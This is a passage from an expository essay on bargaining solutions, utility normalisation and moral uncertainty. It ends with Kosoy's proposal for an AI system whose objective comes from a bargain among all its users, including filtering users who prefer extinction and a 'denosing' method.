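Maximising a weighted sum can allow waste when someone's weight is zero. If there were also a stool that only B wanted, burning it would not lower a sum that gave B no weight. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, solve this by maximising in rounds. Each round chooses among the outcomes left by the one before, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight. They prove that this procedure can reach every outcome on the frontier and no others.

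### Weights that change with the options

Harsanyi's theorem becomes more demanding when the group makes several decisions, because the group has to use the same weights for all of them. Under the Nash solution, a party's implied weight is 1 divided by its gain, so the weights depend on what the parties are bargaining over.

If A and B bargained over the two issues separately, and failing to agree gave both of them zero, they would toss a coin for each issue.

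| Issue | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | A's implied weight | B's implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | 4 |

A's utility counts for five ninths as much as B's in the first decision and five times as much in the second. No single weighted sum has both ratios, so by bargaining over each decision separately, A and B miss the gain from trading one issue for the other.

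Bargaining over both issues at once prevents this loss. But a group that must act on its objective for years would have to foresee every decision before the talks begin. If an unexpected issue comes up, the group can either keep the old weights, which nobody negotiated for that issue, or reopen the whole agreement.

With some rules, the weights vary even between agreements in the same negotiation. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, describes a family of such rules. These rules must satisfy Nash's contraction independence only when everyone has the same largest possible gain both before and after options disappear. They work as if an arbitrator consulted several experts. For each agreement, each expert considers a range of weights and reports the lowest weighted product, and the arbitrator accepts the highest report.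 With one expert who considers only equal weights, the result is the Nash solution. If that expert instead considers all possible weights, the lowest product is the smallest fraction of its largest gain that any party gets, and making this fraction as large as possible gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### Is it irrational to prefer a coin toss?

Peitler and Schlag prove that no arbitrator whose preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms would always choose the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The case of the ground-floor flat shows this. Both solutions select a coin toss over giving the flat outright to A or B. Under the axioms, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so an arbitrator could be indifferent between all three but couldn't prefer the toss to both outcomes.

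The result is old, as Peitler and Schlag acknowledge, and some have taken it as an argument against the axioms. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that giving both people a chance is fairer than handing the prize to one. In an example by Mark Machina (1989), a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose between them, but after the coin lands she refuses to toss it again. Machina argued that she is consistent, since the loser has already had a fair chance.

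Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, replies that the appeal of the coin toss comes from things the problem leaves out:

- People may care how they are treated. If losing a public draw is less painful than being passed over, that belongs in their utilities, and the axioms allow a preference for the public draw. The real test is whether we would still want the coin toss if it happened in secret.
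- A coin toss is a natural way to break a tie, which the axioms also allow.
- A coin toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory assumes an unbiased one.

Peitler suggests that fairness could instead mean equal consideration, and cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5% of its cases. But legal disputes are a poor comparison, because one side often has the better claim.

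The reply about ties is also weaker than it looks. If A's weight were 1.001 and B's were 1, there would be no tie, and a weighted sum would give A the flat for certain, along with every other flat that both wanted equally. Anyone who favours a coin toss at equal weights will probably still want B to have some chance at these weights, and the weighted Nash solution would give B a chance of almost 50%. But if a group gives up the axioms, ordinary decision theory can't represent its preferences with a utility function, which is a serious drawback if the negotiation was meant to produce one.

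### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

A group that accepts Harsanyi's theorem still needs weights, and normalisation is one way to get them. Rescaling each person's utility so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1 gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the original range of their utility.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that summing these 0-to-1 utilities is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. Dhillon and Mertens say the main change is dropping the requirement that the group's preferences be insensitive to intensity. Peitler and Schlag note that the theorem doesn't cover groups in which some members have identical or exactly opposite preferences, and they give simpler axioms that cover these groups too.

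Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. Under this axiom, if only A and B have a stake in a choice and their opposing preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent. The axiom measures strength using probabilities. A's preference for p over q has a strength of 0.2 if moving from q to p is worth as much to A as a 20-percentage-point better chance of A's best option instead of A's worst. Karni and Weymark present this measure as a moral judgement, not a discovery about people's minds. They accept that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ.

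One also has to decide which options determine the range. Peitler and Schlag describe two possibilities:

- The range covers only the options now available. This keeps Arrow's independence condition but allows the group's ranking of two options to depend on what else is available.
- The range covers every option that could arise in that kind of situation. This keeps the ranking of two options the same whatever else is available, but lets preferences about unavailable options affect it.

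In either case, an option that is nobody's best or worst can't change the weights. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first version for bargaining and the second for public policy. For bargaining, they limit the range to agreements that everyone likes at least as much as failing to agree.

The two versions give different results for the kindergarten children. If x and y are the only options, each child has a utility of 1 for one of them and 0 for the other. Plan x wins by 4 to 1, and the sick child dies. If the range also includes each child's death, the extra toy is worth almost nothing to the other four, and y wins easily.

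Peitler and Schlag apply the second version to a monopolist with no production costs that sells to students and adults. The table shows what each group gains from buying at these prices, first in dollars and then as a fraction of what it would gain if the product were free.

| Policy | Price for students | Price for adults | Students' gain | Adults' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $20 | $35 | $10,000 (0.25) | $61,250 (0.25) |
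| One price for all | $30 | $30 | $2,500 (0.06) | $80,000 (0.33) |

In dollars, a single price is better for consumers, who gain $82,500 under it and $71,250 under separate prices. On the 0-to-1 scale, students lose 0.19 and adults gain 0.08 when separate prices are replaced by a single price, so separate prices are better if the groups are the same size. Each dollar students gain counts about six times as much on this scale as a dollar adults gain, because students have less to gain in total.

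The range rule thus favours people who have little at stake in absolute terms, such as poorer buyers or people with a mild wish. When people share a resource, it favours those who need few units to reach their maximum, like the party that wanted 90 units of firewood and got all 90.

### Giving everyone the same variance

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes using the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. We equalise variances by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

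The paper argues that equalizing the variances of people's utilities is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". One reason is that if people's preferences are unrelated, the correlation between a person's utilities and the group's total is proportional to that person's standard deviation, so equal variances give everyone the same correlation with the total.

Suppose A cares only about getting the first of four options, while B likes that one least and has evenly spaced preferences among all four:

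| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The range rule treats A and B alike, so options 1 and 2 tie with a total of 1 each. A's standard deviation is 0.433 and B's is 0.373, so equalising the variances stretches A's range to 2.31 and B's to 2.68, and option 2 wins.

With nine or more options, equal variance gives a single-minded person a wider range than someone with graded preferences. The next table shows the ranges after normalisation. It adds a person who objects to one option and likes all the others equally, and a third convention from *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, which sets the distance between a person's average and best options to 1.

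| Convention | Wants only one option | Evenly spaced preferences | Objects to only one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-1 range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal variance, 4 options | 2.31 | 2.68 | 2.31 |
| Equal variance, 100 options | 10.1 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| Best minus average, 4 options | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Best minus average, 100 options | 1.01 | 2 | 100 |

When there are many options, equal variance gives the widest range to people who feel strongly about one or two and are indifferent among the rest. The smallest possible range, 2, goes to someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half. The third convention gives very large weight to a lone objection.

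In the firewood example, the choice of convention matters about as much as the bargaining rule. If A's utility is linear, B's is √y and we count every division of the 100 loads equally, maximizing the sum gives B 25 loads with 0-to-1 ranges, 37.5 with equal variances and 56 with the third convention. Under the first two conventions, A gets most of the wood because it is insatiable, but under the third it gets less than half.

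Both the variance and the average depend on how we count the options. Suppose that B's favourite, option 2, comes in three nearly identical versions, so that there are six options. Under equal variance, A's range then rises to 2.68 and B's falls to 2.60, so the group chooses option 1, B's least favourite. Having the copies share a single option's weight would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which options count as copies. The 0-to-1 range doesn't have this problem.

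Another objection, from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse by everyone's standards than the opposite series. The objection concerns conflicts between moral theories but applies equally to people. This could happen with the two yes/no issues if we normalise each decision separately. Suppose A values them at 0.9 and 0.1, and B at 0.1 and 0.9. Because each decision has only two options, normalising gives A's and B's preferences the same range, so both decisions are ties. If tie-breaking gives the first issue to B and the second to A, each ends up with 0.1 when both could have had 0.9. Normalising once, over all combinations of decisions, prevents this.

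*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, says that the search for a principled way to normalise each person's utilities had in a sense failed. It adds that any normalisation that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and can be manipulated by lying. The post distinguishes individual normalisations, which use only the person's own utilities, from collective ones, in which a person's scale also depends on what others want. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are collective, because the weights they imply depend on the agreement reached, and therefore on everyone's preferences.

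### The Nash product as a ranking of outcomes

The Nash solution selects a single agreement, but a group may need to rank all its options. Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume an outcome, called the origin, that is among the worst for everyone. They rank outcomes by the product of people's gains from the origin. They prove that this ranking is the only one that meets a set of conditions similar to Arrow's, except that the group may also consider how each person compares an option with the origin.

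An example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose x gives A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 6, while y gives A 4 and B 3. The unit of B's utility is arbitrary, so we can multiply B's gains by 2/3. Then x gives A 2 and B 4, and y gives A 4 and B 2. The two outcomes now differ only in who gets which gain, so a rule that does not depend on names or labels must rank them equally. In general, doubling one person's gain exactly makes up for halving another's, and this exchange leaves the product of their gains unchanged.

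This ranking depends on the choice of origin, just as the Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, so the people who dread the origin most have the least influence over everything else. Any outcome that leaves even one person at the origin has a product of zero, however much it benefits others.

Multiplying gains also causes difficulty with lotteries. Suppose A and B can each gain 5 for certain, or toss a coin to decide who gains 10 and who gains 1. Both expect 5.5 from the toss, so both prefer it. Multiplying their expected gains also favors the toss, with a product of 30.25 against 25. But each possible result of the toss has a product of only 10, so the group would be choosing a lottery between two outcomes that it ranks below the certain one, which violates the expected-utility axioms. If the group instead averaged the logarithms of the products for each result, it would satisfy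 the axioms but reject the toss that both members want. By Harsanyi's theorem, every ranking that is not a weighted sum must either violate the axioms or fail to respect unanimity.

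## Moral theories as negotiators: high stakes and trade across situations

Moral theories can also be parties to a bargain. Someone unsure which of two theories is right can imagine a representative for each and do whatever the representatives would agree on. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves quotes a 2009 proposal of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, meaning the probability they give to its being right. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote. Bostrom didn't specify how the bargaining or the voting works, so the proposal doesn't determine what the person should do.

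### High stakes at low credence

The most popular rule for acting under moral uncertainty, "maximise expected choiceworthiness" (MEC), treats it like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory gives every option a score for choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the moral reasons for it. The person then picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by their credence in each theory. Because MEC uses a weighted sum, it needs a common scale for the theories, and a theory with large enough numbers can outweigh all the others.

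In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives the example of someone who can either save one life for certain or convert one person to a religion. According to the religion, a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. If the person's credence in the religion is one in a million, MEC values the conversion at 1,000 lives and recommends it, even though the person is almost sure it's worthless. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this problem, where a theory with almost no credence determines the choice because so much would be at stake if it were true.

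Defenders of MEC reply that ordinary expected utility theory also favours tiny chances of enormous benefits. Plant answers that giving up one certain life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion doesn't seem a mistake, but choosing the conversion does. MEC requires treating the two choices alike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a fault, and whether any reasonable theory could avoid it.

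### Credence as bargaining weight

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with the weighted Nash solution. Each theory's credence is its assigned weight, and its choiceworthiness scores are its utilities. The solution doesn't depend on the scale of those scores, so nobody has to work out how a sin in one theory compares with a lost life in another.

How finely we divide the theories also makes no difference. Two identical theories with credences of 0.3 each have the same effect as one with 0.6, because the rule raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence, and the powers add up. The rule "follow the theory you find most likely" lacks this property. In another of Plant's examples, someone has 60% credence in consequentialism, which permits eating meat, and 40% in a theory that condemns it. This second rule permits eating meat until the person distinguishes two versions of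 consequentialism, with 30% credence in each, which makes the theory that condemns it the most likely one.

Suppose two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory. Dividing the probability between them is then like dividing 100 units between parties with linear utility, so each theory's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. This is the random dictator point. In the religious example, the person would choose the conversion one time in a million.

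Ignoring the stakes is less attractive in other cases. Greaves imagines someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, but has 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably imply that this person should refrain, and many people would agree. The Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability.

### High stakes within a theory

Stakes can still affect the Nash solution if the bargain covers several issues. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory and 50% in common-sense morality, which score the combinations as follows:

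| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The money matters most to the utilitarian theory, and the killing matters most to common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over both issues at once, she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. Each theory then gains 19 out of a possible 20, measured from −10, the worst score either theory gives to any option on the Pareto frontier. If she treats the decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each, and each theory's expected gain is only 10. As with A and B's two yes/no issues, a theory wins the issue that matters more to it than its other issues, whatever its scores would be on a common scale.

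This causes a problem with theories that rank the options as equal or nearly equal. A theory on which all options are nearly equal in value still has its full weight, since shrinking its scores doesn't change the solution. But if the options are exactly equal, the theory's gain is zero whatever the person does. The product is then zero for every option, so the rule can't choose between them, however low the credence in that theory. Greaves calls this bad and takes it to show a relevant difference between bargaining and moral uncertainty. One could leave such theories out, but then a theory would have full influence if it ranked one option even slightly above another, and none if it ranked them all equally.

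### Fanaticism through fear of failure

Under the Nash solution, a theory can't gain influence by inflating its scores, but it can by having less to lose from disagreement. Suppose someone has 99% credence in an ordinary theory and 1% in a fanatical one, and must choose between two options. Each theory scores its own favourite 1 and the other's 0. The fanatical theory also scores failure to agree at 0, while the ordinary theory may score it far below 0.

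| Score for failure on the ordinary theory | Probability that the person takes the fanatical option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −49 | 50% |
| −99 or lower | 100% |

This case has the same structure as the siblings' wood, with 99% credence in place of the nine siblings who dread losing it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for the last row. The ratio of the fanatical theory's credence to the ordinary theory's credence must exceed the product of two other ratios. The first is the ordinary theory's loss from the fanatical option divided by its remaining gain over failure. The second is the fanatical theory's total gain over failure divided by what it would lose by giving up its favourite option. They find it unclear whether real cases meet this condition. With the random dictator point as the disagreement point, the probability stays at 1% however bad anything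 else is according to the ordinary theory, because neither theory can do better than at this point unless the other does worse.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Many people who are unsure which cause matters most want to divide their donations. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, James is choosing between charities for poverty and for animal welfare, and on either moral theory he considers, each extra dollar to a charity does as much good as the last. Under MEC, he should give everything to one charity unless the two tie. Under the Nash solution, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, he can split the money in proportion to his credences.

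But the Nash solution equally allows him to give the whole sum to one charity chosen at random, with probabilities that match the split, because each theory's expected gain is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin, so they think the Nash solution recommends splitting for the wrong reason. Greaves adds that people also want to hedge when unsure about ordinary facts, such as which of two charities works, but the Nash solution doesn't recommend hedging there.

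These comparisons depend on which version of MEC one has in mind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly compare bargaining with a version that rescales each theory, for example to a common range or variance. It needs no independent way to compare the theories either. The two approaches share some faults, as in the case of a donor with equal credence in two versions of utilitarianism:

| Proposal | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
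|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If we rescale each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, eradicating the disease wins among the first three proposals. The rat experiments have no chance of winning, but adding them widens the first theory's range from 10 points to 70. The differences between its rescaled scores for the other proposals then shrink to a seventh of their former size, and cash transfers win. The Nash solution switches in the same way if the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score overall. Restricting either approach to options on the Pareto frontier can prevent the switch, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rate the two about equal in this respect.

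In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining "seems inferior" to at least one version of MEC. Their reasons are the indifference between splitting and tossing a coin, and the way the answer changes when Jenny combines her decisions. They say the best ground for disagreeing is resistance to fanaticism. The abstract of their 2023 working paper still calls MEC superior. In the 2024 journal article, they no longer rank the two approaches and call the matter "an open question", with the rescaled version of MEC still the main rival. The article still discusses both the lotteries and the problem of combined decisions.

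### Giving each theory its own share

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) build a theory around the wish to split donations. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, and they note that large philanthropists already do something similar. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and on each theory the favoured charity is five times as good per dollar as the other. Under MEC, she would then give everything to deworming.

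In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. If they make no contract, each spends its own share, and this outcome is the disagreement point. Contracts follow the ordinary Nash solution, with equal bargaining powers, because the shares already reflect the credences.

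Jane's representatives have nothing to trade, so she splits her fortune 60–40. This is weak evidence for the bargaining theory, because the model gives out proportional shares at the start. But the starting point affects how much insatiable theories get. Suppose Jane has equal credence in two theories, and the value of her money rises in proportion to the amount on the first and to its square root on the second. If she gives nothing when they disagree, the Nash solution assigns two thirds of the money to the first theory, as it did with the firewood. If each theory starts with half, each keeps half, because neither can give up money without losing by its own standards. An insatiable theory can then get more only by offering the other something in return.

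Contracts become useful when the theories' projects cancel out. Suppose Jane is now equally torn between a theory on which it is good for more people to be born and one on which having children is gravely wrong. One representative would fund a fertility programme and the other would fund contraception, with no net effect on the number of births. Suppose also that, under each theory, giving Jane's whole fortune to its favourite cause is worth 10, giving it to the opposite cause is worth −10, and spending it on bed nets against malaria is worth 3. The representatives then agree to spend everything on bed nets.

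With 80% credence in the first theory and 20% in the second, the two would agree to spend 56% on fertility and 44% on bed nets. This raises the first theory's score from 6 to 6.9 and the second's from −6 to −4.3. Even a theory with £1,000 can gain from a deal with one that has £1, though Plant had suggested it might not bother. If each moved £1 to bed nets, the effect on births would stay the same and both would value the nets.

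Fanatical theories have little power in this marketplace. A religion with a credence of one in a million owns a millionth of the money, and claiming greater stakes doesn't increase its share. The model also limits how demanding morality becomes under uncertainty. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires giving away nearly everything, and otherwise believes such gifts are optional. They may give away only the tenth that belongs to the demanding theory, whereas under MEC even a small credence in that theory could require the full sacrifice.

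Proportional shares also give the representatives an interest in what the person learns. Plant notes that a theory's representative would oppose further study of ethics if the theory stood to lose credence. A person with consistent beliefs can't expect their credence in a theory to fall on average, so a representative whose theory values shares linearly should be indifferent to further study. But a satiable theory loses more from a drop in its share than it gains from an equally likely rise of the same size. Its representative would therefore give up something to keep the person from learning more, which is an odd result for a method meant to deal with ignorance.

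### Choices that can't be split

Some decisions involve nothing that the representatives could own. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another as the water rises. You can save all the animals in one shaft and lose those in the other, or do nothing, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You think two moral theories are equally likely to be right. On one, every animal counts equally, and on the other, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

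Here each representative gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory. Before the draw, they can agree on what the winner will do. Without an agreement, the first theory would save the canaries and expect a value of 15, while the second would save the giraffes and expect 7.5. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9 by a plain count of the survivors, so they agree on that. (The paper puts these values at 16 and 8, which leads to the same agreement.)

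In other cases, no agreement is possible. For example, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless you push a man in front of it, and you have 10% credence in a theory that says you should. The lottery then gives you a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about this. One finds it plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also suggest an alternative, choosing whichever option is most likely to win after the bargaining, so that you never push him. This avoids acting on a random draw, but the theory with 10% credence then has no influence on this decision, or on any of a hundred similar decisions taken separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which version is better.

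### How an insatiable theory loses the small world

An insatiable theory can lose nearly all its influence by bargaining across situations of different sizes. Wei Dai noticed this while thinking about "astronomical waste", the enormous amount of good that unused resources in space could do. Dai had once thought there was a good chance that the universe could support unlimited computation. If Dai's moral theories had bargained then, those most concerned with astronomical waste would have traded away their votes in a limited universe for more votes in an unlimited one. The universe now seems limited, so these theories would apparently have given up their influence over it.

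In a small example, the world contains either 1 unit or 100 units of a resource, with equal probability. A satiable party S wants at most 1 unit in either world and values each part of it equally. An insatiable party I values every unit equally. Both have equal weight, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

If they bargain before learning the size of the world, the product of their expected gains rises as S gets more, until S has a full unit in both worlds. If they bargain after learning the size, they split the single unit in the small world.

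| When they bargain | S and I in the small world | S and I in the large world | Expected units for S and I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the size | 1 and 0 | 1 and 99 | 1 and 49.5 |
| After learning the size | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 99 | 0.75 and 49.75 |

When the two theories bargain early, theory I expects so much from the large world that losing half a unit in the small one reduces its expected gain by only about 0.5%, while the same half unit raises theory S's expected gain by a third. Theory I therefore has no influence in the small world, although it still expects 98% of the resource on average.

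The large world need not be likely. S gets everything in the small world whenever the expected total is at least 2 units, because half of that total is then enough to satisfy S completely. If the large world has 100 units, a probability of 1 in 99 is enough, and if it has a million, about one in a million is enough. Under MEC, a tiny chance of enormous stakes can give a theory control of every decision, but here it can leave the theory with no influence except in the improbable large world.

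In this version I gets nothing in return for its loss, since S would have taken only 1 unit of the large world anyway. Dai's puzzle involves a real trade, which becomes possible if each party owns half of whatever the world contains. S would then own 50 units in the large world and have no use for 49 of them. Before learning the size, S can agree to give I those 49 units if the world is large, in exchange for I's half unit if it is small. The final division is the same as in the first row of the table, but now both parties gain. I's expected holding rises from 25.25 units to 49.5.

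In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates the argument without an actual deal. Since a total utilitarian should have agreed to such a trade, it would be rational to act as though it had happened. Dai grants that a total utilitarian may not accept this, since someone who now knows that the world is small has nothing to gain from keeping a deal that was never made.

### How wide should the bargain be?

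Jenny's two decisions and the two-world example both raise what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. The widest possible bargain would cover everything a person might do in every possible circumstance, and nobody can work that out. A practical rule should therefore give about the same answer for a wide range of narrower descriptions, but the Nash solution doesn't. Any narrower boundary seems arbitrary to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. MEC with a fixed common scale avoids this problem when the issues are separate, but Kaczmarek and colleagues note that MEC with rescaled theories has the same problem.

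Plant regards this as a reminder that decisions are complicated, not an objection in principle. A student might have 60% credence that poverty is the priority and 40% that existential risk is. Splitting a career 60–40 between them would probably lead to little success in either field. If the theories bargain over career and donations together, the student can specialise in one field and give more money to the other.

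Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the bargain should cover the plans that the person can decide on now, a boundary they call decisionism. Nobody can decide on a plan for a whole lifetime, but Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so on this view she should let two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk.

Decisionism doesn't settle the two-world example. A person who doesn't yet know the size of the world can decide on a plan for both cases, and that plan gives the small world to S. After learning that the world is small, they can decide again, and a new bargain would give each party half. The result depends on whether the earlier agreement is binding. If it is binding, evidence they have since rejected can determine what they do for the rest of their life. If it isn't, S has no reason to promise anything in the large world.

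One compromise would bind a person only to agreements that the theories would have made earlier if they had known today's evidence. In the small world, they would have known that the world was small, so theory I would keep its half and Dai's puzzle would disappear, but so would the trade. In the large world, where theory S owns 50 units and wants only 1, theory I would have nothing to offer for the other 49, and theory S would have no reason to hand them over.

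## Bargaining over the values of a whole population

When the bargain is among all the people alive instead of one person's moral theories, it has billions of parties, some with very unusual values. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, in which an AI system gets its objective from a bargain among all its users, has to deal with this. It would face difficulties even if nobody lied and the system knew everyone's true preferences.

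Kosoy made the proposal in 2021, in reply to a post by Wei Dai. Dai argued that most people's morality is largely a way of gaining status in their group, and feared that an AI system that gave people what they want could still produce a future full of waste or suffering. Kosoy answered that a reasonable way of combining values should at least give everyone a "private utopia", a world to their liking and as isolated from other people's as they wish. In these utopias, nobody could simulate another living person without their consent.

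Dai asked why a bargain would produce this last rule. If a large bloc wanted to punish a simulated copy of one notorious person, and hardly anyone objected, the parties might agree to protect everybody except that person.

Kosoy's disagreement point is everyone's death, because she assumes that if the project failed, an AI system with worthless goals would kill everyone. Each user therefore gets an outcome at least as good as death, and the bargaining rule determines how much better it is.

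### One person against a million

Suppose that n people hate one person, X. Everybody values death at 0. X values a private utopia at 1 and considers the worst punishment on offer no better than death. Each of the others values a private utopia at 0.99 and would get the remaining 0.01 if X suffered that punishment. If s is the severity of the punishment, from 0 to 1, the product of gains is

(1 − s) × (0.99 + 0.01s)^n.

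The first 1% of punishment lowers X's gain by 1% and raises each enemy's gain by about 0.01%. The Nash solution therefore doesn't punish X if X has at most 99 enemies. If X has more than 99, X's utility is 100/(n + 1), where n is the number of enemies. With 999 enemies X gets 0.1, and with a million X gets 0.0001, which is barely better than death.

Kosoy saw this risk and expected the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to do better, since it in effect maximises the gain of the worst-off user, measured as a fraction of the largest gain that user could get. In the example, everyone gets 99% of their largest possible gain, whether X has one enemy or a million.

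She added that enormous differences between users' largest possible gains might overturn this result. Suppose one person, M, values a private utopia at only 0.01 and would get the other 0.99 if everybody else suffered. To give M the same fraction of the largest possible gain as everyone else, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has to make everyone else's life much worse. Under the Nash solution, M's wish has no effect once there are 99 potential victims.

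| | What each victim keeps, Nash | What each victim keeps, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A million people mildly want to harm one person | 0.01% | 99% |
| One person desperately wants to harm a million people | 100% | 50% |

The Nash solution thus protects crowds from a fanatic, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution protects an unpopular person from a crowd.

### Users who prefer extinction

Both rules require an agreement that nobody likes less than a failure to agree. If one user prefers everyone's death to any other outcome, the only such agreement is everyone's death. Kosoy therefore thought the system might have to filter out some users before bargaining starts.

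One commenter thought it almost certain that such users exist. If only one person in a billion felt this way, the chance of at least one among eight billion would be over 99.9%. Such people need not be confused, since some antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, might on reflection sacrifice everything for a world without suffering. The commenter expected such views mostly among intelligent and creative people, because one has to reason one's way to them, so a test of mental competence would not identify the people who hold them.

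Nobody in the discussion had a principled rule for whom to exclude. The rule "exclude whoever makes agreement impossible" is not precise enough. Suppose C would rather see everyone die than allow people to create new minds, and D would rather see everyone die than forbid it. The rest of the population could reach an agreement with either of them but not both, and the rule doesn't determine which one to exclude.

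A filter would also give a lot of influence to people who only just pass it. Like the sibling who hardly minded losing the wood, someone who prefers death to 99% of possible futures still leaves room for agreement, but only on the remaining 1%. A slightly stricter filter would exclude that person and let everyone else choose from the other 99% as well.

### Denosing

Kosoy later suggested a method that makes filtering less necessary. It is aimed at "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people experience. She calls it a denosing operator, and it works in two rounds:

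- In the first round, the system replaces each person's utility with what it would be if everyone else's experiences were exactly as that person would like. The users bargain with these altered utilities, and everyone's death is the disagreement point.
- In the second round, the users bargain again with their true utilities. The disagreement point is now the outcome of the first round.

With two people, let a stand for A's experiences, b for B's, and y for everything that neither can observe. A's altered utility is

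D(a, b, y) = the largest value of u(a, b′, y) over all possible b′,

where u is A's true utility. B's actual experiences no longer make any difference to it.

For example, suppose A is devout and wants B to pray, but B would rather dance. Death is worth 0 to both.

| | A's true utility | A's altered utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B dances | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B prays | 10 | 10 | 2 |

In an ordinary Nash bargain, B prays with 50% probability, and each person has an expected utility of 6. If five people shared A's wish, B would have to pray every time. With denosing, A enters the first round as if B were already praying, so A has no reason to ask for it and B dances. A's true wish counts again in the second round, but B can refuse anything worse than dancing, so B still dances, however many people share A's wish.

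The second round allows exchanges that benefit both sides. Suppose A and B each have a habit that adds 1 to its owner's utility and subtracts 3 from the other's. Both keep their habits in the first round and give them up in the second, so each gains 2. Kosoy gives a similar example of two private utopias, each containing something that the other person finds repugnant but its owner could easily do without.

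The method also protects X, because in the first round X's enemies behave as if X were already suffering. The second round can't collapse, because the outcome of the first round is always available. The first round could still fail if someone wanted extinction for reasons unrelated to anyone's experiences, such as a belief that the universe is better without people. For such users, Kosoy suggested "amplified" denosing, which also treats everything unobservable as if it were ideal.

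Amplified denosing again requires deciding whom to single out. Applying it to everyone would leave nobody with a say over y. The commenter pointed out that applying it to anyone too willing to let everyone die might deny a say to altruists who fear futures full of suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to people who would really choose extinction over any suffering, and doubted there were many.

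### Experiences that contain other people

The commenter's main objection was that one person's experiences can include another's. If A wants to experience in full detail what it is like for a copy of B to suffer, A can't have that experience unless the copy suffers. If A gets to decide this in the first round, B has to accept the result in the second. If B gets to decide, A may experience something horrible. For example, someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering might instead experience Hitler's fantasies coming true.

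Kosoy hoped that a more rigorous theory of how minds relate to the physical world would solve this. The operator could then ignore whether anyone simulates another user, so almost any experience would count as satisfying A's wish. She conceded that the theory she had in mind had a bigger unsolved problem. The commenter doubted that the fix would work even then, because A could describe the wish indirectly, as a wish for strong evidence that the person suffering really is B. Blocking all such descriptions might also block harmless wishes that involve other people.

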